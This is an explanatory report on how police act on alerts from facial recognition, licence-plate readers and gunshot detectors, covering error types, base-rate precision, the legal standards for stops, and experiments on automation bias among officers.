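# Police reliance on automated surveillance alerts: trust, error and organisational incentives

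## What automated alerts are and what police may do with them

An automated alert notifies police that a person, vehicle, sound or object may need their attention. Alerts come from software that uses cameras and microphones to detect a face, a licence plate, a loud bang or the outline of a gun. Many alerts lead officers to a wanted person or a stolen car. A false alert misidentifies someone or something, but it looks much like a correct alert on the officer's screen.

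Shortly after midnight on 27 September 2026, a roadside camera from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of licence-plate readers, sent a false stolen-vehicle alert to the work phone of Chester Morris, a police officer in Gunnison, Colorado. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) draws on his incident report and the body-camera video. The plate in the alert differed by one character from the plate on the car he was following, which Kimberly Yadon was driving home with her daughter and her daughter's friend, both 15. Morris asked the dispatcher to look up the plate twice, the second time with the letter O in place of a zero, and neither search found a record of a stolen car. He still stopped the car with his handgun drawn. He then recognised the daughter from his work at her school and told the sheriff's deputies beside him, "This will probably be the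 wrong vehicle." The stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

Morris acted on the alert after two checks had contradicted it. Other officers take no action on alerts. Why do they respond differently, and do the targets, liabilities and habits of police organisations help expose mistakes like this one or help hide them? The answer depends partly on the equipment, because the systems fail in different ways and different people are in a position to notice each kind of failure.

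### The main systems

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, which is the set of people (or, for other systems, vehicles) that police have loaded into the system. London's Metropolitan Police, the Met, usually runs it from a van in a busy street. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists more than 200 deployments between January and early September, most with watchlists of 17,000 to 19,000 people. At Oxford Circus on 12 February, an estimated 41,000 faces passed the cameras and the system produced nine alerts. Police confirmed all nine as correct, made two arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on the other six. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports more than three million faces scanned over a full year, and the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)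 counts 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. Other British forces also use live facial recognition, including Greater Manchester Police, whose *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows watchlists about half the size of London's, at sites including the city's airport.

Investigators use retrospective facial recognition after a crime to search stored photographs for a match to a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The search returns candidates, people whose photographs resemble the probe. British forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page also describes an "operator initiated"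 form, in which an officer decides to photograph someone and search with the picture.

Licence-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate into text and compare the text with a watchlist, which American police call a hot list. They operate on a far larger scale than face recognition. Flock told the Washington Post (*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*) that its more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities record 20 billion scans a month. When police have no plate number, Flock's software can also search for a vehicle by appearance, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Los Angeles has readers on poles and trailers and in some 1,500 patrol cars. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, 2026) counted 210.5 million plate reads there in August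 and September 2025. Alerts from the in-car readers led to 337 recoveries of stolen vehicles and 74 arrests.

Gunshot detectors are networks of microphones on roofs and lamp posts. When several microphones pick up the same bang, software locates the source by comparing when the sound reached each one, and tries to distinguish gunfire from fireworks and backfiring engines. In ShotSpotter, the best-known American system, a company employee reviews the recording before police receive it. The alert gives a place and time but no suspect, so officers who find someone nearby have to decide for themselves what that person's presence means.

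Weapon-detecting cameras are mostly ordinary security cameras, often in schools, with software that searches the video for shapes resembling a gun. The system sends a still picture to a reviewer at the vendor or on the site, who passes it on or cancels it. A dispatcher can check a plate alert against a record, but no such record exists for an object in someone's hand, so the only ways to test a weapon alert are to look more closely at the picture or go to the scene.

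### From the sensor to the prosecutor

Face recognition software converts each face into a string of numbers and gives each comparison between faces a similarity score. The force chooses a threshold, the score above which the system reports a result. The Met set 0.64 at every deployment in its 2026 record. That figure is a point on the software maker's own scale, not a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people, so whoever sets it rules out many possible alerts before an officer sees any. Retrospective searches often return a ranked list of the most similar faces, and even the first may be a poor match. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, warn that as biometric databases grow, searches become more likely to turn up a close match even when the real culprit is not in the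 database.

A person may then review the alert. For searches of the British database, a trained operator compares the pictures and passes any match they accept to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Either can reject the match. Plate alerts often skip this stage. In Los Angeles they appear on the patrol car's computer, and in Gunnison one arrived on a phone, so the officer on the road was the first person to examine it.

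An officer who receives an alert can still decline to act. Los Angeles policy requires officers to try to verify a plate alert before a stop, but 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that they often do not. The Inspector General found that the department does not fully or accurately document what officers do after an alert, so it is hard to establish how often they skip this check. The check matters because officers who believe a car is stolen often make what the department calls a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor, and order the driver out.

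Judges and prosecutors become involved later, if at all. American police who have identified a suspect from a photograph may ask a judge for an arrest warrant, and the judge can refuse. But the judge decides on the officer's sworn statement, and can weigh the weakness of a face match only if the statement discloses it. A prosecutor can drop the case, usually after the suspect has spent time in custody. No judge or prosecutor was involved in the Gunnison stop, where the officer holding the phone was the last person able to prevent a mistake.

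### Four faults that look alike

In a wrong match, the software pairs a picture with a different person or vehicle that looks similar. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) gives an example from San Diego, where police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. A search by appearance returned another red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

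A misread is an error in the characters the camera records, as in the Gunnison alert. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera misread a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

A correct read of an out-of-date record happens when the plate really is on the watchlist and should have come off it. The Los Angeles Inspector General found 161 alerts in two months that officers had confirmed as accurate plate matches, for vehicles that turned out not to be stolen. Often the police had already recovered the car, or someone had reported it as not stolen after all, and the record had stayed in place. The department blamed delays by other police forces and by owners in clearing plates. (404 Media describes the 161 as people pulled over. The Inspector General counted alerts, and an alert can lead to an investigation without a stop.)

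Lastly, the system can correctly match someone police should never have listed. Officers in three Colorado jurisdictions put drivers' plate numbers on a Flock hot list by mistake, and police then stopped those drivers repeatedly. Officers can also list someone improperly on purpose. The Washington Post describes a Florida deputy who added a young actress to a plate reader's watchlist and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

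Even after the event, people confuse camera misreads with wrong entries in police records. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a car reviewer who was test-driving a Range Rover. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) blamed the camera, and the Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread. 404 Media traces the stop to a California police department that had entered the plate as stolen. If 404 Media is right, the camera read the plate correctly, and a more accurate one would have sent the same alert.

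The distinction matters because a check that catches one fault can miss another. An officer can catch a misread in seconds by comparing the plate on the car with the plate in the alert. That comparison does not reveal an out-of-date record, and the 161 Los Angeles alerts had all passed it. A dispatcher who searches the same out-of-date database will find the same error, so the officer needs to ask the force that entered the record whether it is still valid. If that force listed the wrong plate, it may well say yes, and only the original crime report or the driver's papers will reveal the mistake. A wrong match may involve no faulty record, so the officer has to establish who the person is or where the car was.

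The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, attributes about a third of the cases it collected to machine error and the rest to people entering or interpreting data wrongly. It drew its cases, 27 at first and 37 in the later list, from press reports and court records, which favour frightening incidents. The cases therefore cannot show how common each fault is, but they do establish that all four faults have led armed officers to confront innocent people.

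### What the law requires

In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court set that standard in Terry v. Ohio (1968), which requires the officer to be able to point to specific facts rather than a hunch. An arrest requires the higher standard of probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect has committed a crime. Courts sometimes treat a stop with drawn guns and handcuffs as an arrest and require probable cause for it.

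Both standards depend on what the officer knew at the time, so a stop can be lawful even if the alert behind it was false. The same principle counts against an officer who, like Morris, has learned something that undermines the alert. In United States v. Hensley (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a man based on another department's bulletin, provided that the issuing department had reasonable suspicion. A hot list is a bulletin of this kind, so an officer who acts on one relies on grounds that the issuer may not have had.

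English law requires "reasonable grounds for suspecting" for most stop-and-search powers and for arrest without a warrant. For arrest, the officer must also reasonably think it necessary. The House of Lords explained the test for suspicion in O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (1996), a case from Northern Ireland. The arresting officer must actually suspect the person, and the information in the officer's mind must be enough to make a reasonable observer suspect them too. An order from a superior is not enough by itself. Police in either country need no grounds merely to speak to someone in the street, so their response to a live face alert can begin with a conversation.

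For retrospective face searches, many forces add their own rule that a match is a lead, not evidence. The Home Office says that results "are not evidential and are treated as intelligence", and that investigators must always look for corroboration before they take a decision. Corroboration means evidence against the suspect that does not derive from the match. A second officer who agrees that the same two photographs look alike provides a useful check on the software, but no such evidence. The rule does not specify how much corroboration is enough. The Home Office's assurance that nobody decides solely on a match describes what policy requires, but investigators do not always comply, and this has contributed to several wrongful arrests.

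### Trust, reliance and obedience

An officer may act on an alert without believing it. Trust is a belief about a system, for instance that it is usually right. Adensamer and Klausner observe that people tend to see algorithms as more objective and neutral than human beings, and that this view also spares them from having to justify their own actions. Reliance means letting the system's output influence a decision, whether or not that is warranted. Obedience means acting because a supervisor or policy requires it. An officer who thinks the plate reader is wrong half the time may still pull the car over because the sergeant expects a response to every alert.

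Officers can also trust an alert without relying on it. According to 404 Media, Los Angeles police took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that set off alerts in the two months of the audit. Those officers may have doubted the alerts, been busy with something more urgent, or lost sight of the car. The Met took no action on six people at Oxford Circus, all of whom had been correctly matched.

Morris's conduct is hard to interpret for the same reason. His second query, with an O for a zero, might have been a sensible precaution against a common misreading. It might also have been a search for a version of the plate that would justify the stop, which would come close to automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence because of the output. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Better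 information about error rates could change what an officer believes about the cameras, while the Gunnison department's decision to stop responding to Flock alerts works regardless of what its officers believe.

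## How often an alert is wrong

Judging whether officers rely too much on alerts requires knowing the alerts' precision, meaning the share of them that are correct. An officer who acts on alerts that are nearly always right is behaving sensibly, even when one turns out to be wrong, but acting the same way on alerts that are mostly wrong is relying on them too much. Police forces tend to publicise the false-alert rate instead, which can be very low at almost any level of precision.

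### Why a tiny false-alert rate does not settle the matter

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines two measures of accuracy for live facial recognition. The false-alert rate is the number of people who are not on the watchlist but set off an alert, divided by everyone who walks past. The hit rate, which the College calls the true recognition rate, is the share of occasions on which a listed person walks past and the system produces an alert. Precision depends on both, and also on the base rate, which is the share of listed people among those the cameras scan:

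precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alert rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top of the fraction is the number of correct alerts per face scanned. The bottom is the number of alerts of either kind.

The College advises that the false-alert rate should be 0.1 per cent or less in most circumstances. Suppose 20,000 people pass a camera that only just meets this standard, one in 1,500 of them is on the watchlist, and the system recognises 90 per cent of those who are. It would correctly flag about 12 of the 13 listed people and wrongly flag about 20 others. An officer who receives an alert would therefore have about a 12 in 32 chance of approaching the right person, even though the system wrongly flags only one in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist.

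A lower false-alert rate reduces the share of alerts that are wrong, provided the crowd includes people on the watchlist. In the table below, the crowd changes but the equipment stays the same, with ten false alerts for every three million faces and a hit rate of 90 per cent.

| Listed people among passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,500 | 1,800 | 10 | 99% |
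| 1 in 100,000 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |

### London's streets and London's stations

The Metropolitan Police's deployments resemble the top row. The entries in its log for 6 January to 16 October 2026 add up to 2,878 alerts from an estimated 4.6 million faces, and police confirmed 17 of the alerts as false. That is about one false alert for every 270,000 faces, and a precision of roughly 99.4 per cent. The year to September 2025 was similar, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Precision was much lower in 2020, when 87.5 per cent of the force's alerts were false, according to SE Londoner.

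British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began its own trial at London Bridge station in February 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one alert, which was false, according to *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Guardian report. That is, if anything, a lower false-alert rate per face scanned than the Met's, but the precision was zero because the only alert was wrong.

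A single alert is weak evidence about precision, although a system as precise as the Met's would have only about a one in 170 chance of getting its sole alert wrong. The absence of correct alerts is stronger evidence of a difference, since 500,000 faces would have produced about 300 correct alerts at the Met's rate. The software is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because both forces use versions of NEC's NeoFace, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* (2026) and coverage of the Met's system. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports the force's own explanation, which is that it deliberately set a high bar for the seriousness of the offenders it was looking for, so few such people may have passed the cameras.

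The system may also have missed wanted people who did pass. The College notes that a force can measure the hit rate only by "seeding" a watchlist with known people, such as its own staff, and counting how often the cameras find them. Without such a test, an absence of alerts may mean that no wanted person came by or that the system failed to recognise one. British Transport Police has since extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

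On these results, a Met officer is justified in treating an alert as a good reason to approach someone and ask their name. An officer at a railway station has far less reason to think an alert is correct, even though it is the same kind of alert from the same maker's software.

In November 2026, police in Western Australia announced nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 faces, which they presented as an error rate of 0.00065 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputed the choice of denominator. Police also reported 122 arrests, contacts with 146 registered sex offenders and ten people located for welfare checks. If each of those came from a separate correct alert, about 3 per cent of alerts were wrong, nearly 5,000 times the published figure. The police figure is the risk that a person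 walking past the camera triggers an incorrect alert, while the 3 per cent is the risk that an officer responding to an alert has the wrong person.

An average can also hide differences between groups. BBC News reported that eight of the ten people whom the Met's system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. How likely such a result is by chance depends on the share of passers-by who were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten in about one year in 18. If three in ten were, it would do so in about one year in 600.

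### What a longer watchlist does

A larger watchlist gives the software more faces that it can confuse with a passer-by's. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this with software from Corsight, which supplies Essex Police. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system produced a false alert for one face in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the watchlist, and for one in 57,000 with 1,800 images. The hit rate was 89 per cent in both cases.

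In the Essex test, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. Both results work out to about one false alert in every 100 million comparisons between a passer-by and a listed face. The College of Policing, however, tells forces that crowd size greatly affects the number of false alerts and that watchlist size affects it only "to a lesser extent".

Longer lists do not always reduce precision, because they may also produce more correct alerts. At the laboratory's rates, precision is about 77 per cent when one person in 15,000 in the crowd is on the shorter list. If the force makes the list ten times longer, precision stays the same if ten times as many listed people walk by, but falls to about 25 per cent if none of the added people ever come to that street. A force can therefore make its alerts less precise by using a national list with a camera on a local high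 street, even if every name belongs on the list.

Laboratory figures do not reliably predict performance on the street. Essex Police reported one incorrect alert from more than 383,000 match attempts, while the laboratory's rate for even the shorter list implies about seven. But in a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors, the Essex system recognised only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89 per cent in the laboratory.

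That shortfall matters much less to an officer with an alert than to anyone who treats the absence of an alert as evidence that a person is not wanted. In the top row of the table above, cutting the hit rate from 90 to 50 per cent lowers precision by less than one percentage point, because correct alerts still vastly outnumber false ones.

### Plate readers: misreads and old records

Licence-plate alerts can be much less precise than the Met's face alerts. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles from Flock cameras in 2023 and 2024. It found that 1,011 of them, or 71 per cent, were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026), which draws on records that Business Insider obtained. One driver's plate set off repeated stolen-car alerts because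 the software kept reading a 9 as an 8.

Flock attributes the result to the installation. It told reporters that Roseville had asked for rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends, and was using older hardware. The department lists photographing only the rear of vehicles as a privacy safeguard, so the city may have given up some accuracy to avoid photographing drivers. But the records contain complaints from police supervisors about "blatant misreads", and a message from a Flock product manager who was writing code to improve the system. Poor camera positions and weak software could both have contributed, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

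Police preferences also contribute to wrong alerts. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Flock representative who explained that police want an alert if any of the characters on their hot list appear in a plate, since a witness may remember only part of one. The system would therefore match a search for "34 DTM" with a car whose plate reads "34 10 DTM". The company says it trains officers to notice the difference. Low precision is therefore partly the result of a setting chosen to avoid missing cars, and that setting is reasonable only if somebody checks every alert.

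Roseville's police department says that a dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and contacts the agency that listed it, and that an officer must then see the physical plate and read it back. The department reports no stop or arrest from any of the 1,011 misreads and continues to use the system. If those checks work as described, an officer there has good reason to act on an alert that has passed them and almost no reason to act on any other.

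A citizens' oversight committee in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, Illinois, counted police stops rather than alerts. *May 2024 Flock Analysis* (Barnhart, 2024), a memo from the committee's chair to the village board, covers 21 months in which eight cameras scanned more than five million plates. Police reported 37 stops to the committee, 32 of them for suspected stolen vehicles. In 15 of those 32, the car was not stolen, which the memo attributes to out-of-date entries in the state's police database. Every driver and occupant in the mistaken stops was black, except in one stop where police gave the race as unknown.

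The memo argues for cancelling the village's contract, which the committee majority wanted. It also covers only 32 stops, 15 of them errors, so the underlying error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 31 to 64 per cent. *Research and insights*, by the local campaign group Freedom to Thrive Oak Park, gives a separate count for the first ten months. It puts mistaken stops at 40 per cent and attributes them to officer error as well as old data. In one stop, the officer did not verify the plate.

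Roseville found misreads while Oak Park found old records, largely because they counted at different stages. Police stop only a fraction of the cars that set off alerts. Oak Park received nearly 30,000 alerts in 2024, according to Wednesday Journal's *With immigration concerns, Flock's future in Oak Park debated* (2025), but the committee heard of no stops in the first four months of that year. Officers who look at the plate before stopping a car will discard most misreads, which leaves mainly out-of-date records. Roseville's 416 correct matches may also include some out-of-date records, so the 29 per cent is best treated as an upper limit on the precision of its alerts.

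### Why a search can return someone when the culprit is absent

Retrospective face searches have another form of the base-rate problem. Some photograph always ranks highest, so unless a threshold removes weak matches, the search returns candidates even when the right person is not in the database.

Suppose the culprit's photograph is in the database in four out of ten searches, and the software always ranks it first when it is there. No real system can do this well with blurred security footage. The person at the top of the list is still innocent in six out of ten searches. Better software cannot change that, because the culprit is not in the database in those six. The investigator cannot tell in advance whether the database includes the culprit, because that would require knowing who committed the crime.

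A threshold lets a search return nothing, but it is less effective when the database is large. Corsight's software made one false match in every 100 million comparisons in the Essex test. At that rate, a search of the 19 million photographs on the Police National Database for someone who was not in it would return at least one false candidate about one time in six. The national database uses different software and often poorer pictures, so the figure only illustrates the scale of the problem. False candidates also become more convincing as the database grows, as Adensamer and Klausner warned. The closest stranger among 19 million people will usually look more like the culprit than the closest among 10,000. A strong resemblance is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a search of millions than when a witness points out a neighbour.

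### What official counts leave out

The Met's log separates alerts that police confirmed as true from those they judged true without confirmation, of which there were about 50 in 2026. The matching column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros, so whenever police classified an alert without establishing who the person was, they recorded it as true. Another 13 alerts have no classification, including all seven at Bromley on 29 September, a deployment that led to four arrests. If all of these uncertain alerts had been false, the Met's precision would still have been about 97 per cent. That would still support the force's claim of high accuracy, but the number of unconfirmed errors could be several times the 17 it has confirmed.

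A "true" alert means only that the system matched the right face, not that police had grounds to arrest the person or should have listed them. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, pointed out that most of the people the Met's system flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. Some were listed because officers wanted to check that they were complying with court orders, which is lawful but doesn't establish whether they had done anything wrong. With gunshot detectors, police often can't determine even whether an alert was correct, because officers who find nothing can't tell a false alert from a shot that left no evidence.

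Other errors come to light only after police have acted, so a count that ends when an officer accepts an alert would record them as successes. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a Flock camera misread an SUV's plate, and officers detained a couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back. The officers realised the mistake several minutes later, according to the Institute for Justice.

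The counts often leave out searches. Roseville's 71 per cent covers only automatic alerts. The department says searches are the more common use of its cameras, but gives no error rate for them. 404 Media mentions a woman who spent 13 days in jail after police investigating a fatal hit-and-run searched Flock's system for a black Dodge Durango, the kind of car she drove. The camera may have identified her car's colour and model correctly, in which case a tally of misreads would not include her case.

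## Do officers defer to the machine or to their own judgement?

An officer who receives an alert usually has other information too, such as what they can see of the car in front of them, a dispatcher's reply or their own knowledge of the street. Psychologists have found that when an automated output conflicts with information of this kind, some people follow the output despite having good reason to doubt it, and others reject it when it is right.

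### What counts as automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues, who studied decisions in highly automated cockpits, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) apply this definition to policing in *‘Just like I thought’*. Under this definition, the pilot or officer uses a mental shortcut, taking the output as the answer and no longer looking for other information.

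*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong automated advice despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might stop a car because of a stolen-vehicle alert even though the car's plate visibly differs from the one in the alert. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. An officer beside a face recognition camera might half recognise a wanted man from a briefing but let him pass because the camera did not flag him. That could happen often with a system like the one in Essex, which missed about half of the actors on its watchlist who walked past it.

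Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, as when an officer who thinks a driver looks like a thief notices only signs that the car is stolen. Selective adherence is the form this bias takes with automated advice. The officer acts on alerts about drivers they already suspected and finds reasons to doubt other alerts.

Algorithm aversion means trusting one's own judgement over automated advice despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

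Reliance can be justified, as when a Metropolitan Police officer approaches someone after a live facial recognition alert. The officer would be biased if they kept treating the person as wanted after seeing good proof that they had the wrong person. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore need cases in which the system's advice is wrong and the user could have discovered the error. They also need to know what users would have done without the advice.

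### The Dutch police experiment

In May 2021 Selten and colleagues sent an online survey, through four local police departments, to about 400 Dutch officers with experience of street-level work. They analysed answers from 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios. In each scenario, the perpetrators of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing had just fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places on a map to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of the two places.

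The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most of them would consider right. Cash-machine robbers usually head for a motorway in a fast car, for example, so of the two places, the one near the motorway entrance matched professional judgement. The system recommended one of the two at random, sometimes with a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7 and chose a place.

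| Average trust in the recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It agreed with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| It disagreed with professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Disagreement lowered trust by 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a small one. Officers were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the recommendation.

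Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "do not blindly trust AI technologies" and follow advice that confirms what they already thought. Their evidence about trust supports this better than their evidence about behaviour, because they do not report separately how often officers followed confirming and conflicting advice. Their published statistics imply that officers followed the advice in about 170 of the 294 scenarios. It agreed with professional judgement in only 132, so officers must have followed it in at least 38 of the 162 scenarios in which it disagreed. If disagreement affected officers' choices only through trust, it would have lowered the chance of their following the advice by only about two percentage points.

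Those 38 or more choices might show deference to the machine, or they might come from officers who preferred the less usual place anyway. A fifth group chose a place without any recommendation, and their choices could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers excluded this group because they could not use it to test their registered hypotheses. Also, neither place was objectively wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how often officers commit errors of commission, and it gives little support to the suggestion that automation bias is less of a risk in policing than in aviation.

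The survey differs considerably from the decision an officer makes about an alert. Its scenarios concerned escape routes, on which experienced officers already have opinions, and the officers answered with no suspect in front of them. An officer who receives a live face alert about a passing stranger may have no opinion for the alert to contradict, and has to compare two faces, which takes a different skill.

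### Advice that fits a stereotype

Stereotypes can also affect whether people accept a prediction. Selten and colleagues compare their findings with experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who asked participants to assess teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The source made no significant difference, so the researchers found no automation bias. But regardless of the source, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A further study with Dutch civil servants did not reproduce this pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent national scandal over discriminatory benefit-fraud checks had made officials more alert to such bias.

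The two Dutch projects measured different things. Officers in the escape-route experiment drew on experience that may well have been right, whereas in the other project, ethnicity was no evidence of a teacher's performance. If police rely on stereotypes when judging alerts, they will check a false alert least carefully when the person it flags fits their idea of a criminal. That would seriously weaken officers as a check on a biased system, because their errors would tend to fall on the same people as the system's. None of these experiments tested this possibility with police alerts.

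### Explanations raised trust more than accuracy

Software makers could try to counter deference and dismissal by showing officers why the system reached its result. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Serving officers were reluctant to take part while Europe was debating its AI Act.

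In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to send a patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice, with a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither. They had to make a final decision within a three-minute limit. The explanations listed the factors behind the AI's choice, such as past crime and the day of the week, along with the system's confidence level and areas of uncertainty. Participants gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one.

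No kind of explanation made participants better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The retired officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. This is weak evidence, because the 12 officers were spread over four versions and each average comes from about three people. Among the 180 members of the public, explanations had no significant effect on trust, although they rated the visual and combined versions as more useful than no explanation.

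The retired officers chose correctly in about four of eight rounds, and the public in about three. The researchers arranged the rounds so that the AI assistant was right in four and the investigation notes were right in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have scored slightly better than the officers did with both sources. The "correct" answers were artificial, since nobody can know the right place for a patrol. But the result fits the Dutch police experiment, where explanations also made no measurable difference.

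The participants' comments suggest a reason. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation, so an explanation could have little influence on them. Twelve members of the public wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it took too much effort.

### West Point cadets and the public

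In a May 2025 survey, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a visual task with right and wrong answers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from what the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

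In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates the rates at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

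Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably far too high, because the researchers counted anyone who received correct advice and did not switch answers as having rejected it. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore be cases where participants kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

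The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice rounds and the public only 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age and knowledge of AI, but the model can't account for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became familiar, or for other traits of people who choose a military academy. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

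In the survey, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. The cadets seem to have responded to information about reliability, which suggests that officers might too if they were told the precision of their alerts.

General knowledge of AI may help less. In the 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. However, only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not predict who followed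 wrong advice.

### Officers who worked around the software

Fieldwork on predictive policing has found different attitudes among police. Predictive-policing software forecasts where crime is likely or who may be involved in it. PredPol, a well-known American product, marked small areas for patrol based on the type, place and time of past crimes.

For *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 people in four British police organisations, including officers, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector hoped smartphones would direct officers to places and tasks much as Uber directs drivers. He expected resistance and proposed awarding officers points for visiting the places the software chose.

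Many officers with experience of the tools were unimpressed. The head of a digital policing unit said some predictions were obvious, such as that shop theft would occur in shopping centres. An officer who specialised in domestic violence felt disrespected by the idea of a machine replacing his expertise. Others pointed out that the software learned from records that reflected police decisions about whom to stop, so "hotspots get hotter" as patrols there generate more records. The most sceptical said they would ignore the tools or switch them off, and some planned to switch them on but rarely follow them.

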